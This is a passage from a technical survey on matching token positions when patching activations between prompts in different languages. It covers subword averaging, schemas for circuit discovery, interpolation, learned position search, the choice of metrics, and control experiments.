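Averaging lowers performance by about 4 to 5 percentage points in English and 32 in Arabic. These averages use the subwords' vectors from before the first layer, which contain no information about order, so two words made of the same subwords in a different order would get the same entry. Averaging vectors from layer 10 may work better, because those vectors reflect the tokens before them.

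Mehta and colleagues repeated the comparison in 14 languages with a Qwen3 model. Entries from last subwords worked best for most languages in non-Latin scripts, while averages worked best for languages in the Latin script. Last subwords worked poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Scottish Gaelic and Amharic, presumably because the model combines their subwords badly. Either rule can therefore bias a comparison between languages. Writing back averages could make Gujarati seem less aligned with English than it is, and using last subwords could do the same to Scottish Gaelic. The within-language ceiling, measured with the same rule, shows how much of the loss occurs without any change of language.

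### One vector in several positions

In a patch from English into German, writing the vector for "squirrel" only at *chen*, the last subword of *Eichhörnchen*, leaves *Eich* and *hörn* in the prompt. Writing it at all three positions removes them, but the word then gets more attention than it should.

An attention head gives every position a score, exponentiates the scores, and divides each by the total. Let $a$ be the exponentiated score of one copy and $R$ the sum for all other positions. If one copy scores as much as everything else combined, then $a = R$, and the share of attention that goes to the copied vector is

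$$\frac{a}{a+R} = \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{with one copy}, \qquad \frac{3a}{3a+R} = \frac{3}{4} \quad \text{with three}$$

This assumes that *Eich* and *hörn* received almost no attention before the patch. If they received some, overwriting them makes $R$ smaller and the share even larger. With six copies, the share is six sevenths, or 86%. The patch therefore gets stronger as the tokenizer splits the target word into more pieces, because it inserts more copies of the English vector. A researcher could mistake this for the model responding especially well to English vectors in a heavily split language.

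The calculation treats the three copies as equal, but position encoding can make them unequal. With rotary encoding, the score also depends on the distance between the copy and the token that attends to it. If the second copy counts half as much as the first and the third a quarter as much, the copies' share is $1.75/2.75$, or 64%. If a head attends most strongly at a particular distance, an added copy could score higher than the original, and the share could exceed three quarters. BLOOM's encoding, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, so more distant copies count less. In models that add a learned position code to the initial vector, all three copies contain the code of the English source position, so their scores are equal and the share is exactly three quarters in the first layer that reads them. After a patch at one layer, the copies can diverge, since later copies can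 attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

If the scores are equal, subtracting $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) from each copy's score restores the share to one half. In other cases the correction is approximate. The researcher can also write the vector at *chen* alone and block later tokens from attending to *Eich* and *hörn*. This removes the leftover subwords without adding copies, but the attention they would have received goes to other tokens. Both changes interfere with the model beyond the patch, so the within-language ceiling should include them too.

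Models can process repeated copies of a vector, but they may treat them as a repetition. To test whether a vector represented a word, Kaplan and colleagues wrote it into all four slots of the prompt "x x x x" and checked whether the model continued with that word. Mehta and colleagues likewise wrote one vector into every placeholder in a list. These prompts are meant to produce repetition, but in a translation prompt, three copies of "squirrel" could lead the model to write the English word again instead of translating it. The researcher might then mistake this for a failure to transfer the concept.

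### The same words in two scripts

If the last subword can stand for the whole word, patching should work about equally well however the tokenizer splits the word. *RomanLens* comes close to testing this, because it patches the same words in two spellings. Hindi मछली ("fish"), for example, becomes *machhalee* in Latin letters. The language and meaning stay the same, but the spellings share no characters, so their tokens differ.

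The experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The source prompts translated a word into Italian from Hindi, written in either Devanagari or Latin letters, and the target prompts translated a different word from Malayalam into Italian. The researchers patched at the last subword, as Dumas and colleagues had, and measured the probability of the Hindi word's Italian translation. They then repeated the comparison using activations averaged over source prompts in several Indian languages, once in their native scripts and once in Latin letters.

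The results for the two spellings were almost the same. The KL divergence between them, which measures how much two distributions differ, stayed below 0.01 over 200 samples for both single and averaged sources. Both spellings used the same target prompt, including the subwords that the patch left in place. The model therefore seems to build a similar vector at the end of the word from two different sets of subwords.

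The paper gives no token counts for the patched words in either script, so it is unclear how different those sets were. Serval found that the newer Gemma 3 tokenizer uses only 1.34 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, so if Gemma 2's is similar, the native spellings may not have had many pieces either. The model has also probably seen one spelling more often than the other, and if the less familiar spelling has fewer pieces, the two effects could cancel out. The averages could also hide individual words that transfer much better in one script.

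Splitting the same word differently can greatly change how a model processes it. Busigin and Pinter split "median" into *med* and *ian*, and the last subword's vector in Llama 2 had a similarity of 0.92 to that of the unsplit word. When they split it into *media* and *n*, the similarity was 0.26, and the model continued as if *n* began a new word, such as "nation". This doesn't contradict *RomanLens*, because the tokenizer's usual splits occur throughout training, while "median" is probably never split after *media* there. To vary only the tokenization in Hindi, a researcher could keep the native script, split each word in two different ways, and patch from both versions.

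### Keeping only words that match

The usual way to avoid these choices is to keep only words that are a single token in both languages, or that have the same number of subwords in both. Even in English, a single-token filter removes most of the vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter needed such words as a reference for their artificial splits. They started with 338,850 distinct English words from three public lists, of which these remained:

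| Tokenizer | Single-token words | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7,521 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 | 8,933 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 28,006 | 8.3% |

The list contains many words people hardly ever use, so the remaining words make up a much larger share of ordinary text than of the list. The filter mainly removes rare words, technical terms and proper names. This is a serious loss for experiments on facts, because their prompts are usually about people, places and works.

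In a comparison of two languages, a word and its translation must both be single tokens to pass the filter. With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, about a quarter of the German words in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* were single tokens, so at most about a quarter of the English–German pairs made from those words could pass. Adding a third language can only reduce the number.

Keeping only single-token words may exclude some languages altogether. Mehta and colleagues ran Qwen3's tokenizer on translations of the same text into 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, although its text had a similar number of characters. When a tokenizer has no entry for a character, it encodes the character as several bytes, so even a one-character word can take several tokens. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese, yet its tokenizer splits them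 into far more tokens than Māori, which it doesn't support.

The words that pass are mostly common, and the model has had many chances to learn them in both languages, so results from them may overstate how much the languages share across the whole vocabulary.

Restricting the experiment to single-token words may also change which mechanism it measures, so it may miss part of what the model does with longer words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, disabling the attention heads that copy meanings harms translation much more than it harms verbatim copying. The difference is smaller for single-token words, possibly because the heads that copy tokens can then help with translation.

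Requiring equal token counts keeps more words and lets the researcher copy whole spans in order. But it favours names and related words that both languages spell alike, since the tokenizer splits identical spellings the same way. A model can transfer these words by copying letters, without any shared concept.

Körner and colleagues took nouns from Multi-SimLex, a word list with human translations, without filtering source words by token count. They paired concepts whose translations had no words in common in any of the 11 languages. This gave them 398 concepts, compared with about 100 in earlier experiments of this kind. They still had to patch at the last subword, so the problems of incomplete assembly and leftover pieces remain. A researcher could instead equalize the counts by splitting "squirrel" into three tokens, but would first have to check that the model still assembles the word,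 as it does from *med* and *ian* but not from *media* and *n*.

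## Matching parts of the prompt by role, or ignoring position

Researchers can also patch within each language instead of copying vectors between languages. For example, they can patch from a Chinese prompt about France into a Chinese prompt about Japan, do the same in English, and then compare which parts of the model mattered. They still need a rule for matching effects, because an effect at the fourth English token has no obvious counterpart in Chinese. They can match effects by the role of the words, such as subject or relation, or add up each component's effects over the whole prompt, ignoring position.

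### Scoring connections by role

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used roles to find circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a given task without the rest. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, with a separate copy at each token position. The edges are the connections through which one node's output reaches another. For Llama 3 8B, one prompt has more than 25 million edges on average, too many to patch one by one, so the researchers estimate the effect of patching the edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ in prompt $x$:

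$$g_x(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $M$ is the output of interest, such as the right answer's lead over a wrong one. The vectors $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on this prompt and on a contrasting one, and the gradient $\nabla_v M(x)$ measures how $M$ responds to a small change in the input to $v$. Attention edges between different positions need a longer formula but get the same kind of score.

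Each score belongs to particular token positions, so it can't simply be averaged over prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues therefore write a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover every prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" fills the subject span, and in another prompt "Black Plague" fills the same span with two words. For the English prompts about capitals, the spans could be relation ("The capital of"), subject ("France") and end ("is"). The method then has four steps:

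1. Score every edge between token positions in every prompt.
2. Add up the scores of all token edges that link the same two components in the same two spans, and average these sums over the prompts.
3. Build the circuit on an abstract graph in which each span counts as one position. Start at the output and keep adding the edge with the largest absolute score that connects to the circuit so far.
4. Map each chosen edge back to all the token edges it represents in a given prompt, disable the other edges, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

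If $f_x(e)$ is the set of token edges in prompt $x$ that the abstract edge $e$ represents, and $D$ is the set of prompts, the score in step 2 is

$$g_{\mathcal S}(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Suppose an attention head at the end of the prompt reads the country's name. In one prompt, "France" is a single token and its edge scores 0.7. In another, the tokenizer splits "Liechtenstein" into three tokens, whose edges score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Summing the scores within each prompt gives 0.7 and 0.8, and averaging those sums gives the abstract edge from subject to end a score of 0.75.

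Haklay and colleagues tested this on three English tasks with GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B. Circuits built with schemas reproduced the full model's answers about as often as circuits without positions, but had far fewer edges.

### Having a language model write the schema

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the prompts and the model. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas instead. Claude received three groups of five prompts, proposed a schema for each group and merged the three proposals. The researchers accepted the result if Claude could apply it to at least 80% of these prompts, putting every token in exactly one span and keeping the spans in order. Claude then labelled the remaining prompts one at a time. Depending on the task, its labels agreed with a person's for 81.5% to 100% of the spans.

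The schemas improved when Claude also received a list of the tokens that most affected the studied model's output. Without this list, Claude put all four digits of the first year in one span for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". With the list, it separated 17 from 41, as the human-written schema does, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those from human-written schemas.

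A researcher comparing several languages should ask Claude for one schema that covers the prompts in all of them. If Claude wrote a separate schema for each language, it might split "capital" from "of" in English but keep 的首都 together in Chinese, and the circuits would differ because of the labels. A list of influential tokens could cause the same problem, since these tokens may differ between languages.

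### When languages order the roles differently

Every prompt must have the same spans in the same order. This restriction matters most for translations. "The capital of France is" is ordered relation, subject, end, while Xの首都は is ordered subject, relation, end. Reordering the labels doesn't help, because attention only moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The English graph has edges from relation to subject and the Japanese graph has edges from subject to relation, so the prompts can't share a schema.

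Haklay and colleagues encountered the problem even in English. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The recipient's name comes first in half of the prompts and second in the other half. They wrote a separate schema and built a separate circuit for each half. A schema that gives both names the same label would fit all the prompts, but it would mix the signals from two people the model has to tell apart.

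A researcher could likewise build one circuit for English and one for Japanese, and compare only the edges that exist in both, from subject to end and from relation to end. This can make a shared mechanism look specific to each language. Suppose the model combines the subject, here a country, with the relation at whichever comes second, then moves the result to the last token. The important edge then runs from subject to end in English and from relation to end in Japanese, although the model performs the same operation in both.

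Rewording the English prompt as "France's capital is" gives it the Japanese order. Words without a counterpart are a smaller problem, because the method allows empty spans if Claude repeatedly fails to label a prompt without them. Tokens that cross a boundary between roles, such as 都是 in the Qwen example, are harder because each token can belong to only one span. If 都是 belongs to the end span, the relation span loses the first position where the model has processed the whole word for "capital".

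### Adding or averaging within a span

When a language's words split into more tokens, there are more token edges to add up. An attention head can link $mn$ pairs of positions between a span of $m$ tokens and a later span of $n$ tokens, and $n(n+1)/2$ pairs within a single span of $n$ tokens, counting each token's attention to itself. A one-token word has one pair and a three-token word has six. If every pair contributes an irrelevant 0.02, the totals are 0.02 and 0.12, and the head seems more important in the language whose words split into more tokens.

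Averaging removes this difference but can cause a larger one in the other direction. Suppose a head reads the meaning of a word mostly from its last subword:

| Word | Scores of its tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| squirrel | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *Eich-hörn-chen* | 0.05, 0.05, 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The head reads both words equally well, but averaging makes it seem a third as important in German. This case is realistic because models often concentrate a word's meaning at its last subword. The sum is also easier to interpret. Because the scores are linear estimates, their sum estimates the effect of patching all the edges at once. This estimate is too high if several subwords carry the same information and patching any one of them would be enough.

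Two recent English studies average over positions instead. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count letters, averages patching scores over positions to combine prompts of different lengths. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how models cope with corrupted text, reports the mean absolute effect per position, separately for corrupted and intact tokens. A per-position average is reasonable in these studies because it measures how much a typical token matters. Between languages, it depends on the tokenizer as well as the model, since a typical token is a whole word in one language and a third of a word in another.

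### Interpolating between fixed markers

Some prompts consist of sections with headings, and the headings can serve as anchors for a position map. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses them for prompts that ask a model to choose between two investments. If two neighbouring anchors are at $a_k$ and $a_{k+1}$ in one prompt and at $b_k$ and $b_{k+1}$ in the other, linear interpolation sends a position $p$ between them to

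$$\pi(p) = b_k + \frac{p - a_k}{a_{k+1} - a_k}\,(b_{k+1} - b_k)$$

rounded to the nearest token. One pair of prompts in the paper has 166 and 142 tokens. The longer prompt contains an extra section of 24 tokens, which sets a deadline of eight months and has no counterpart in the shorter one. The text around it is the same, so the map simply moves later positions back by 24, and position 120 matches position 96. Interpolation is safe here because the sections it matches contain the same tokens.

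Translated sections don't. Put the sentence about France between the headings "FACT:" and "ANSWER:", and number the tokens from the colon of the first heading, which is position 0. The next anchor is then at position 6 in English and at position 5 in Chinese, so the map multiplies each English position by 5/6:

| English token | Position | Interpolated position | Chinese token |
|---|---|---|---|
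| The | 1 | 0.83 | 法国 (France) |
| capital | 2 | 1.67 | 的 (of) |
| of | 3 | 2.50 | halfway between 的 and 首 |
| France | 4 | 3.33 | 首 (first half of "capital") |
| is | 5 | 4.17 | 都是 (second half of "capital", plus "is") |

The map sends only "is" to a token that contains its translation. It preserves how far into the section a token is, which tells us little about the token's meaning when the word order differs.

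Forms with one short entry per field work better, for example "COUNTRY: France" followed by "QUESTION: capital". Each field then contains one word, and only the number of subwords varies. Anchoring only at the headings can still match a word to the wrong subword. A one-token word lies halfway between the headings on either side, so interpolation maps "squirrel" to *hörn*, the middle subword of *Eichhörnchen*. Adding the last token of each field as an anchor maps "squirrel" to *chen*, the last subword.

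### Learning which positions to patch

A researcher can also train a network to find the positions instead of choosing them by hand. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama 3 8B. The network receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the model's internal states for two prompts. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it should select "nna", the last subword of "Vienna", and "Paris", so that the patched model answers "France". It also chooses which directions within those states to replace, so that the patch changes the country but not the city's other attributes.

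During training, the network gives every pair of tokens a weight between 0 and 1, and the patch can mix several source vectors. During testing, the researchers keep only mutual best matches, as SimAlign does. Unlike an aligner, the network learns from whether the patched model gives the desired answer.

On RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one attribute of a thing without changing its others, HyperDAS scored 84.7 on average, while a method that always patches the last token of the name scored 76.0. Better positions may not explain the whole gain, because HyperDAS also chooses the directions differently. A version of HyperDAS that had to use the same rule to choose the positions it reads from and writes to scored 76.9.

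The positions it chose are harder to explain than the score. For three-token city names, the better-scoring version almost always read from the last token of the source name but wrote to the second-to-last token of the target name. In layer 29, it often wrote to punctuation in code-formatted prompts, where nobody had previously found such attributes. These positions may contain information that researchers had overlooked, or a vector inserted there may push the output in the right direction even though the model doesn't normally store such information there.

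Sun and colleagues show that a flexible search easily finds such solutions. They trained three versions of their network that differed only in how strongly training penalized linking one source token to several target tokens. With mixed patches, all three scored about 94% on the same kind of entity. Without the penalty, the network copied the last token of the source name to most of the target prompt. With too strong a penalty, it blended all the source vectors. Both versions failed when required to match tokens one to one, so a high score alone is not evidence of a correct position map. The network could also have learned to intervene only when the prompt was about the chosen attribute, without finding where the model stores that attribute. Sun and colleagues blocked this shortcut by hiding the relevant part of the target prompt from the network.

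A search trained on English–Japanese pairs could likewise learn a conversion that makes English vectors work in Japanese prompts, and the researcher would mistake this for a correspondence already in the model. Training the search on pairs within each language and then applying it unchanged between languages would limit this risk, because the search could not adapt to the cross-language answers.

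### Comparing heads and ignoring where they act

Other studies compare the model's components and need no position map. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied how Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. They patched activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects and measured how much the preference for "has" over "have" changed. Attention head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. Two heads in layer 17 also had the same roles in both, one pushing the output toward the correct verb form and the other pushing it away.

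They compared individual heads only at the last token, so their method doesn't ignore position entirely. They also left out Spanish words that the tokenizer splits, and they give no overall measure of overlap. Their strongest evidence is an intervention in which they took the direction that separates singular from plural in the English outputs of head 7 and added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences. This changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. An English direction that changes the predicted Spanish verb is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the head's rank in two lists.

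Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared all the heads of BLOOM-560M on the task with Mary and John, in English and Chinese. For 50 prompts per language, they estimated how much each head contributed to the residual stream and counted how often the contribution exceeded a threshold. The correlation between the English and Chinese counts was 0.72. The correlation between this task and an unrelated one about past tenses, both in English, was 0.48. Much of the 0.72 may therefore reflect heads that are active in almost any text. The difference between the two correlations is still evidence of sharing, but some of it may come from sentence structure, because the Chinese prompts are translations of the English ones and the past-tense prompts are structured differently.

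Such comparisons can also detect differences between languages, as in the past-tense task. The prompts have the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which English continues with "walked" and Chinese with an unchanged verb. In Qwen2-0.5B, heads that copy the verb were active in both languages, but a head that favours past-tense forms was frequently active only in English. When the last MLP blocks were disabled, the rate at which the correct English verb was the top prediction fell from 58% to 18%. The Chinese rate stayed at about 25%, though it was already low.

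In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and several models. They patched each attention head between prompts with different pronouns, arranged the effects in a grid of layers and heads, and correlated the grids of different languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar grids. The grids of languages without such changes were less similar to these, and English's grid was more similar in the third person singular, where the verb adds *-s*. The main comparison uses the absolute values of the effects, so a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another counts as shared.

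Gidi and colleagues then used roles to check what the shared heads do. For heads among the 20 most important in both languages, they measured how much attention went to the pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else. The mean similarity of these profiles between languages was about 0.93. High values are easy to reach with only three categories because "everything else" takes most of the attention in every language. I calculated from the reported shares that even the average profiles of languages with and without agreement have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the researchers describe the two groups as clearly different. The 0.93 would be easier to interpret alongside the value for unrelated heads.

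### Counting shared features

Researchers can also compare features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognizable property, such as "plural noun". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few such directions. For 23 languages, they summed each model's vectors over all the tokens of a sentence and trained classifiers to recognize grammatical properties, such as gender or tense, from the sum. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

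For two languages with feature sets $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For some properties, two languages' feature sets overlapped by as much as 50%, measured as shared features divided by all distinct features in the two sets. With 32 features in each set, that means about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Disabling the features that at least two languages shared reduced the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, near chance, so the classifiers depended on them.

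Because the vectors are summed over the sentence, a plural feature counts equally whether it is active at a noun, an article or a verb. This is useful for comparing languages that mark plurals on different words, but the overlap can't show whether the model uses the feature in the same way in each language. Languages with more tokens per sentence also produce larger sums. Simply counting every feature active at least once in a text would have a related problem. A text with twice as many tokens gives each feature twice as many chances to appear, so a language whose text is split into more tokens could seem to have many features of its own.

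### What a total over positions hides

Haklay and colleagues measured how much information is lost by adding up scores over positions. They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the English task with Mary and John twice, once by summing the scores, so that positive and negative scores at different positions could cancel, and once by summing their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9% between rankings that used the same method on different samples of prompts.

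Adding up absolute values also has a disadvantage, because an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When the researchers ranked edges by their largest effect instead, 17.5% of the top 1% changed, compared with 3.6% between samples. These figures are for English only. The distortion could be larger between languages, because a language that uses more tokens has more positions where small effects can add up.

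With invented scores for two attention heads, the totals could mislead in both directions:

| Head and language | At the country | At "capital" | At the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, English | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head A, Chinese | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head B, English | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Head B, Chinese | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

When effects are summed over all positions, head A is equally important in both languages, though it acts at different words in each. It may combine the country with the relation at whichever comes second, or it may do two unrelated things. By the same totals, head B seems to matter only in Chinese, although its effect at the country is the same in both languages.

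To tell the two explanations for head A apart, a researcher has to examine what the head reads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the signals that make each head attend to a particular token. In GPT-2 small, the same head copies the recipient's name, "Mary", to the output whether it comes before or after "John". But the signals that direct the head differ so much between the two orders that their cosine similarity is negative. When the recipient comes second, the signals mark the name as the second item of a pair, a cue that can't work when the name comes first.

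They also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The model used many of the same components across languages, but often with different signals. When they grouped the circuits by similarity, the prompts separated first by the order of the names and then by language. Circuits also differed more between languages with less similar syntax (a correlation of 0.83), although four languages give only six pairs. If the order of two names affects a circuit more than the language does, a comparison of English with Japanese has to include English prompts with the names in both orders.

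## Checking whether a result depends on the alignment

A few extra experiments can show whether a result depends on the position map, although no one can show in advance that the map is right. Experiments within one language should come first, because if a patch fails between two Japanese prompts, its failure between English and Japanese may not be due to the map. All these checks need a measure of success that doesn't favour certain positions or languages.

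### What to measure

Most patching studies measure either the probability of an answer or the logit difference between two answers. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts all scores into probabilities. In the Chinese prompts about capitals, the logit difference is the score of 巴黎 (Paris) minus that of 东京 (Tokyo).

The choice of metric affects which positions seem to matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP outputs at every token position in GPT-2 XL, using English prompt pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Fierro and colleagues found a similar distortion in EuroLLM and relied mainly on logits.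 A researcher who measures probability may therefore be too confident that the last subword is the right place to patch.

Changes in probability are also hard to compare across languages. A patch that raises the log-odds of Paris by 2 raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 2% to only 13%. The same effect can therefore appear as a gain of 38 percentage points in one language and 11 in another, just because the model gave Paris a lower probability in the second language before the patch.

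Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which largely avoids both problems but ignores every token except the two answers. A patch that badly disrupts the output can still reverse the order of those answers. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, therefore count a reversal only if the two answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. They tested a rule of the form "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat" in six languages, using the same English answer words throughout so that tokenization couldn't affect the scoring. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses the difference between the two answers' probabilities, for cases where other tokens take much of the probability.

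Thavarasa and Sukumar also express the effect as a fraction of the largest expected change:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

where $D$ is the logit difference. $R$ is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it has the full effect. Between languages with different answer words, $D_{\text{source}}$ should come from a target-language prompt about the source concept, here the Chinese prompt about France, because the English run predicts "Paris" rather than 巴黎. $R$ becomes unstable when the denominator is small. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops such pairs, which left 229 of 256 in one task. A comparison of languages should report how many pairs each language loses.

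*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that summing log-probabilities over tokens gives lower scores to answers that the tokenizer splits more finely. Comparing the same answer's score before and after the patch removes this fixed penalty.

If a measure tracks only one answer, a general disturbance can look like transfer. Zhou and colleagues checked only whether the source country's capital became more likely. They also tried an affine map, which, unlike their rotation, can stretch the vectors and add a constant to them. It made the source's capital more likely, but also the target's, often by more. If the log-probability of Paris (the source's capital) rises by 2 and that of Tokyo (the target's) rises by 3, the patch counts as a success even though Tokyo's lead has grown.

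The researchers exposed this by subtracting one change from the other, which gave a negative result for the affine map, and they left that map out of their main results. Their stricter measure is the change in the logit difference under another name. Converting logits into probabilities subtracts the same term from both log-probabilities, and it cancels:

$$\Delta \log p(\text{Paris}) - \Delta \log p(\text{Tokyo}) = \Delta\left[\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Tokyo})\right]$$

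### The ceiling within one language, and chance

The first check is to measure the within-language ceiling, using the same position rule, layers and metric as the cross-language patch. If the ceiling is high, the chosen position can carry the information. Zhou and colleagues ran this check for all their target languages.

A ceiling is hard to interpret without the success rate of a patch that carries no relevant content. Zhou and colleagues measured this with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. If $r$ is the random rate, $c$ the cross-language rate and $k$ the ceiling, then $(c - r)/(k - r)$ is the share of the distance from chance to the ceiling that the patch covers. For their English-to-German patches, this gives:

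| Relation | Random vector ($r$) | Rotated English vector ($c$) | Ceiling ($k$) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 48.5% | 79.7% | 97.6% | 64% |
| Country to continent | 5.3% | 53.3% | 87.9% | 58% |
| Landmark to city | 38.9% | 60.7% | 76.7% | 58% |
| Work to author | 17.4% | 47.0% | 54.5% | 80% |
| Work to composer | 64.3% | 78.6% | 75.0% | 134% |

A random vector almost always makes the source's continent less likely, so chance for continents is far below 50%. The English vector covers nearly as much of the distance from chance to the ceiling for continents as it does for capitals. A reader who assumed that chance was 50% everywhere would wrongly conclude that continents hardly transfer at all. For composers, the experiment can't reliably distinguish a perfect patch from a meaningless one, because with only 56 pairs, the 95% interval for random vectors (51% to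 76%) overlaps the one for the ceiling (62% to 85%).

### A paraphrase with a different token count

A map that copies vectors by token number can pass the ceiling test if both prompts use the same template and both names have the same number of tokens. To detect such a map, the researcher can patch from "The capital of France is" into a paraphrase, "As every schoolchild knows, the capital of Japan is", where the country has a different token number. A second paraphrase, "Japan's capital is", also changes the word order, so it can be used to measure how much reordering weakens the patch's effect without any change of language. This check is a proposal, as no study of patching between languages appears to have used paraphrases this way.

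It is also possible to change only the token boundaries, because most text can be split into vocabulary entries in many ways. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, did this to the prompts of six tasks in 27 languages. The text stayed the same, and the average scores fell by these proportions:

| Model | Random alternative splits | One token per character |
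|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

On one task, they repeated the test using only splits within 5% of the usual token count. Most of the loss remained, so equal token counts don't make two prompts equivalent.

Ghosh and Jyothi also used the models' sentence vectors to search for translations, and changing the splits lowered accuracy in all three models. Splitting alone can make two languages look less alike. The size of these losses doesn't carry over directly to ordinary prompts, because models rarely encounter such splits in training. For the same reason, a patch's failure only on an artificial split is weaker evidence of a bad map than its failure on a natural paraphrase.

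### An unrelated concept at the same position

Next, the researcher patches in the vector for Brazil and counts how often Paris becomes more likely relative to Tokyo. If this happens nearly as often as with the vector for France, the patch is damaging the target's information or pushing the output in some general direction. Several studies include a version of this check. Ravisankar and colleagues, for example, used unrelated questions that share an answer letter. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's main experiment, vectors from unrelated prompts reversed the answer in about 4% of cases.

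A related concept is a better control than random noise. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) disabled the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to a model's answer to a factual question. The log-probability of the right answer fell by less than 0.02 when they disabled 100 random neurons, but by 3 to 7 when they disabled the neurons for a different fact. With only the random control, they would have attributed all the damage from disabling the original neurons to the fact in question.

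Since a vector for Brazil also adds wrong content, an average over many source prompts can be a fairer control. In the translations where Qian and Scherrer found that a vector from another sentence lowered quality by 2.35 points, the average lowered it by 0.34. Using the average as the control roughly halves the apparent effect of the content. Averaging shortens the vector, but they rescaled it to the usual length, so the difference in length can't explain the result.

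The Brazil control needs no extra patches if the experiment already covers every pair of countries. The researcher only has to store the logits of all the capitals in each run.

### The right concept at the wrong position

If the vector for "France" works just as well at 的 ("of") as at 日本 (Japan), its success at 日本 is not evidence that the map is right, because the model may use the vector wherever it is patched in. This check is also a proposal, at least as a control for a map between languages.

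Patching from a wrong position in the source prompt gives an exact control if that position comes before the country. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "of" can't depend on the country because the model hasn't reached it yet, so the vector is identical in the prompt about Germany. Patching it into 日本 (Japan) therefore can't transfer France, and how often Paris still becomes more likely measures the chance rate for that position. "Is" would be a poor choice because its vector may contain information about the country. Japanese and Chinese prompts begin with the country, so this test requires adding an opening phrase before it.

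A test that patches the wrong position has to use the same layers as the patch at the right one. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's English prompts, patching the number reversed the answer in up to 83% of cases around layer 14 of Gemma 3 4B but had no effect by layer 20. By then the last token carried the result of the comparison.

Some researchers may get a wrong alignment from their software without choosing it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, cuts the source activations to the target's length and copies each one to the same position in the target. This is reasonable for prompts that begin with the same text, but not for translations.

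### Every source position with every target position

The English prompt about France has five tokens and the Chinese one about Japan has about four, which makes about 20 pairs of positions. Trying every pair at every layer of a 32-layer model takes about 640 patched runs per pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda patched every position and layer in English, as did *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, but both copied activations between corresponding positions. Trying every pair of positions between two languages appears to be new.

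If a different pair of positions works much better than the mapped one, the map is wrong or incomplete. If no pair comes close to the ceiling, separate processing becomes more plausible. But the information may instead be spread over several tokens, so the researcher should also patch all the subwords of the country's name together.

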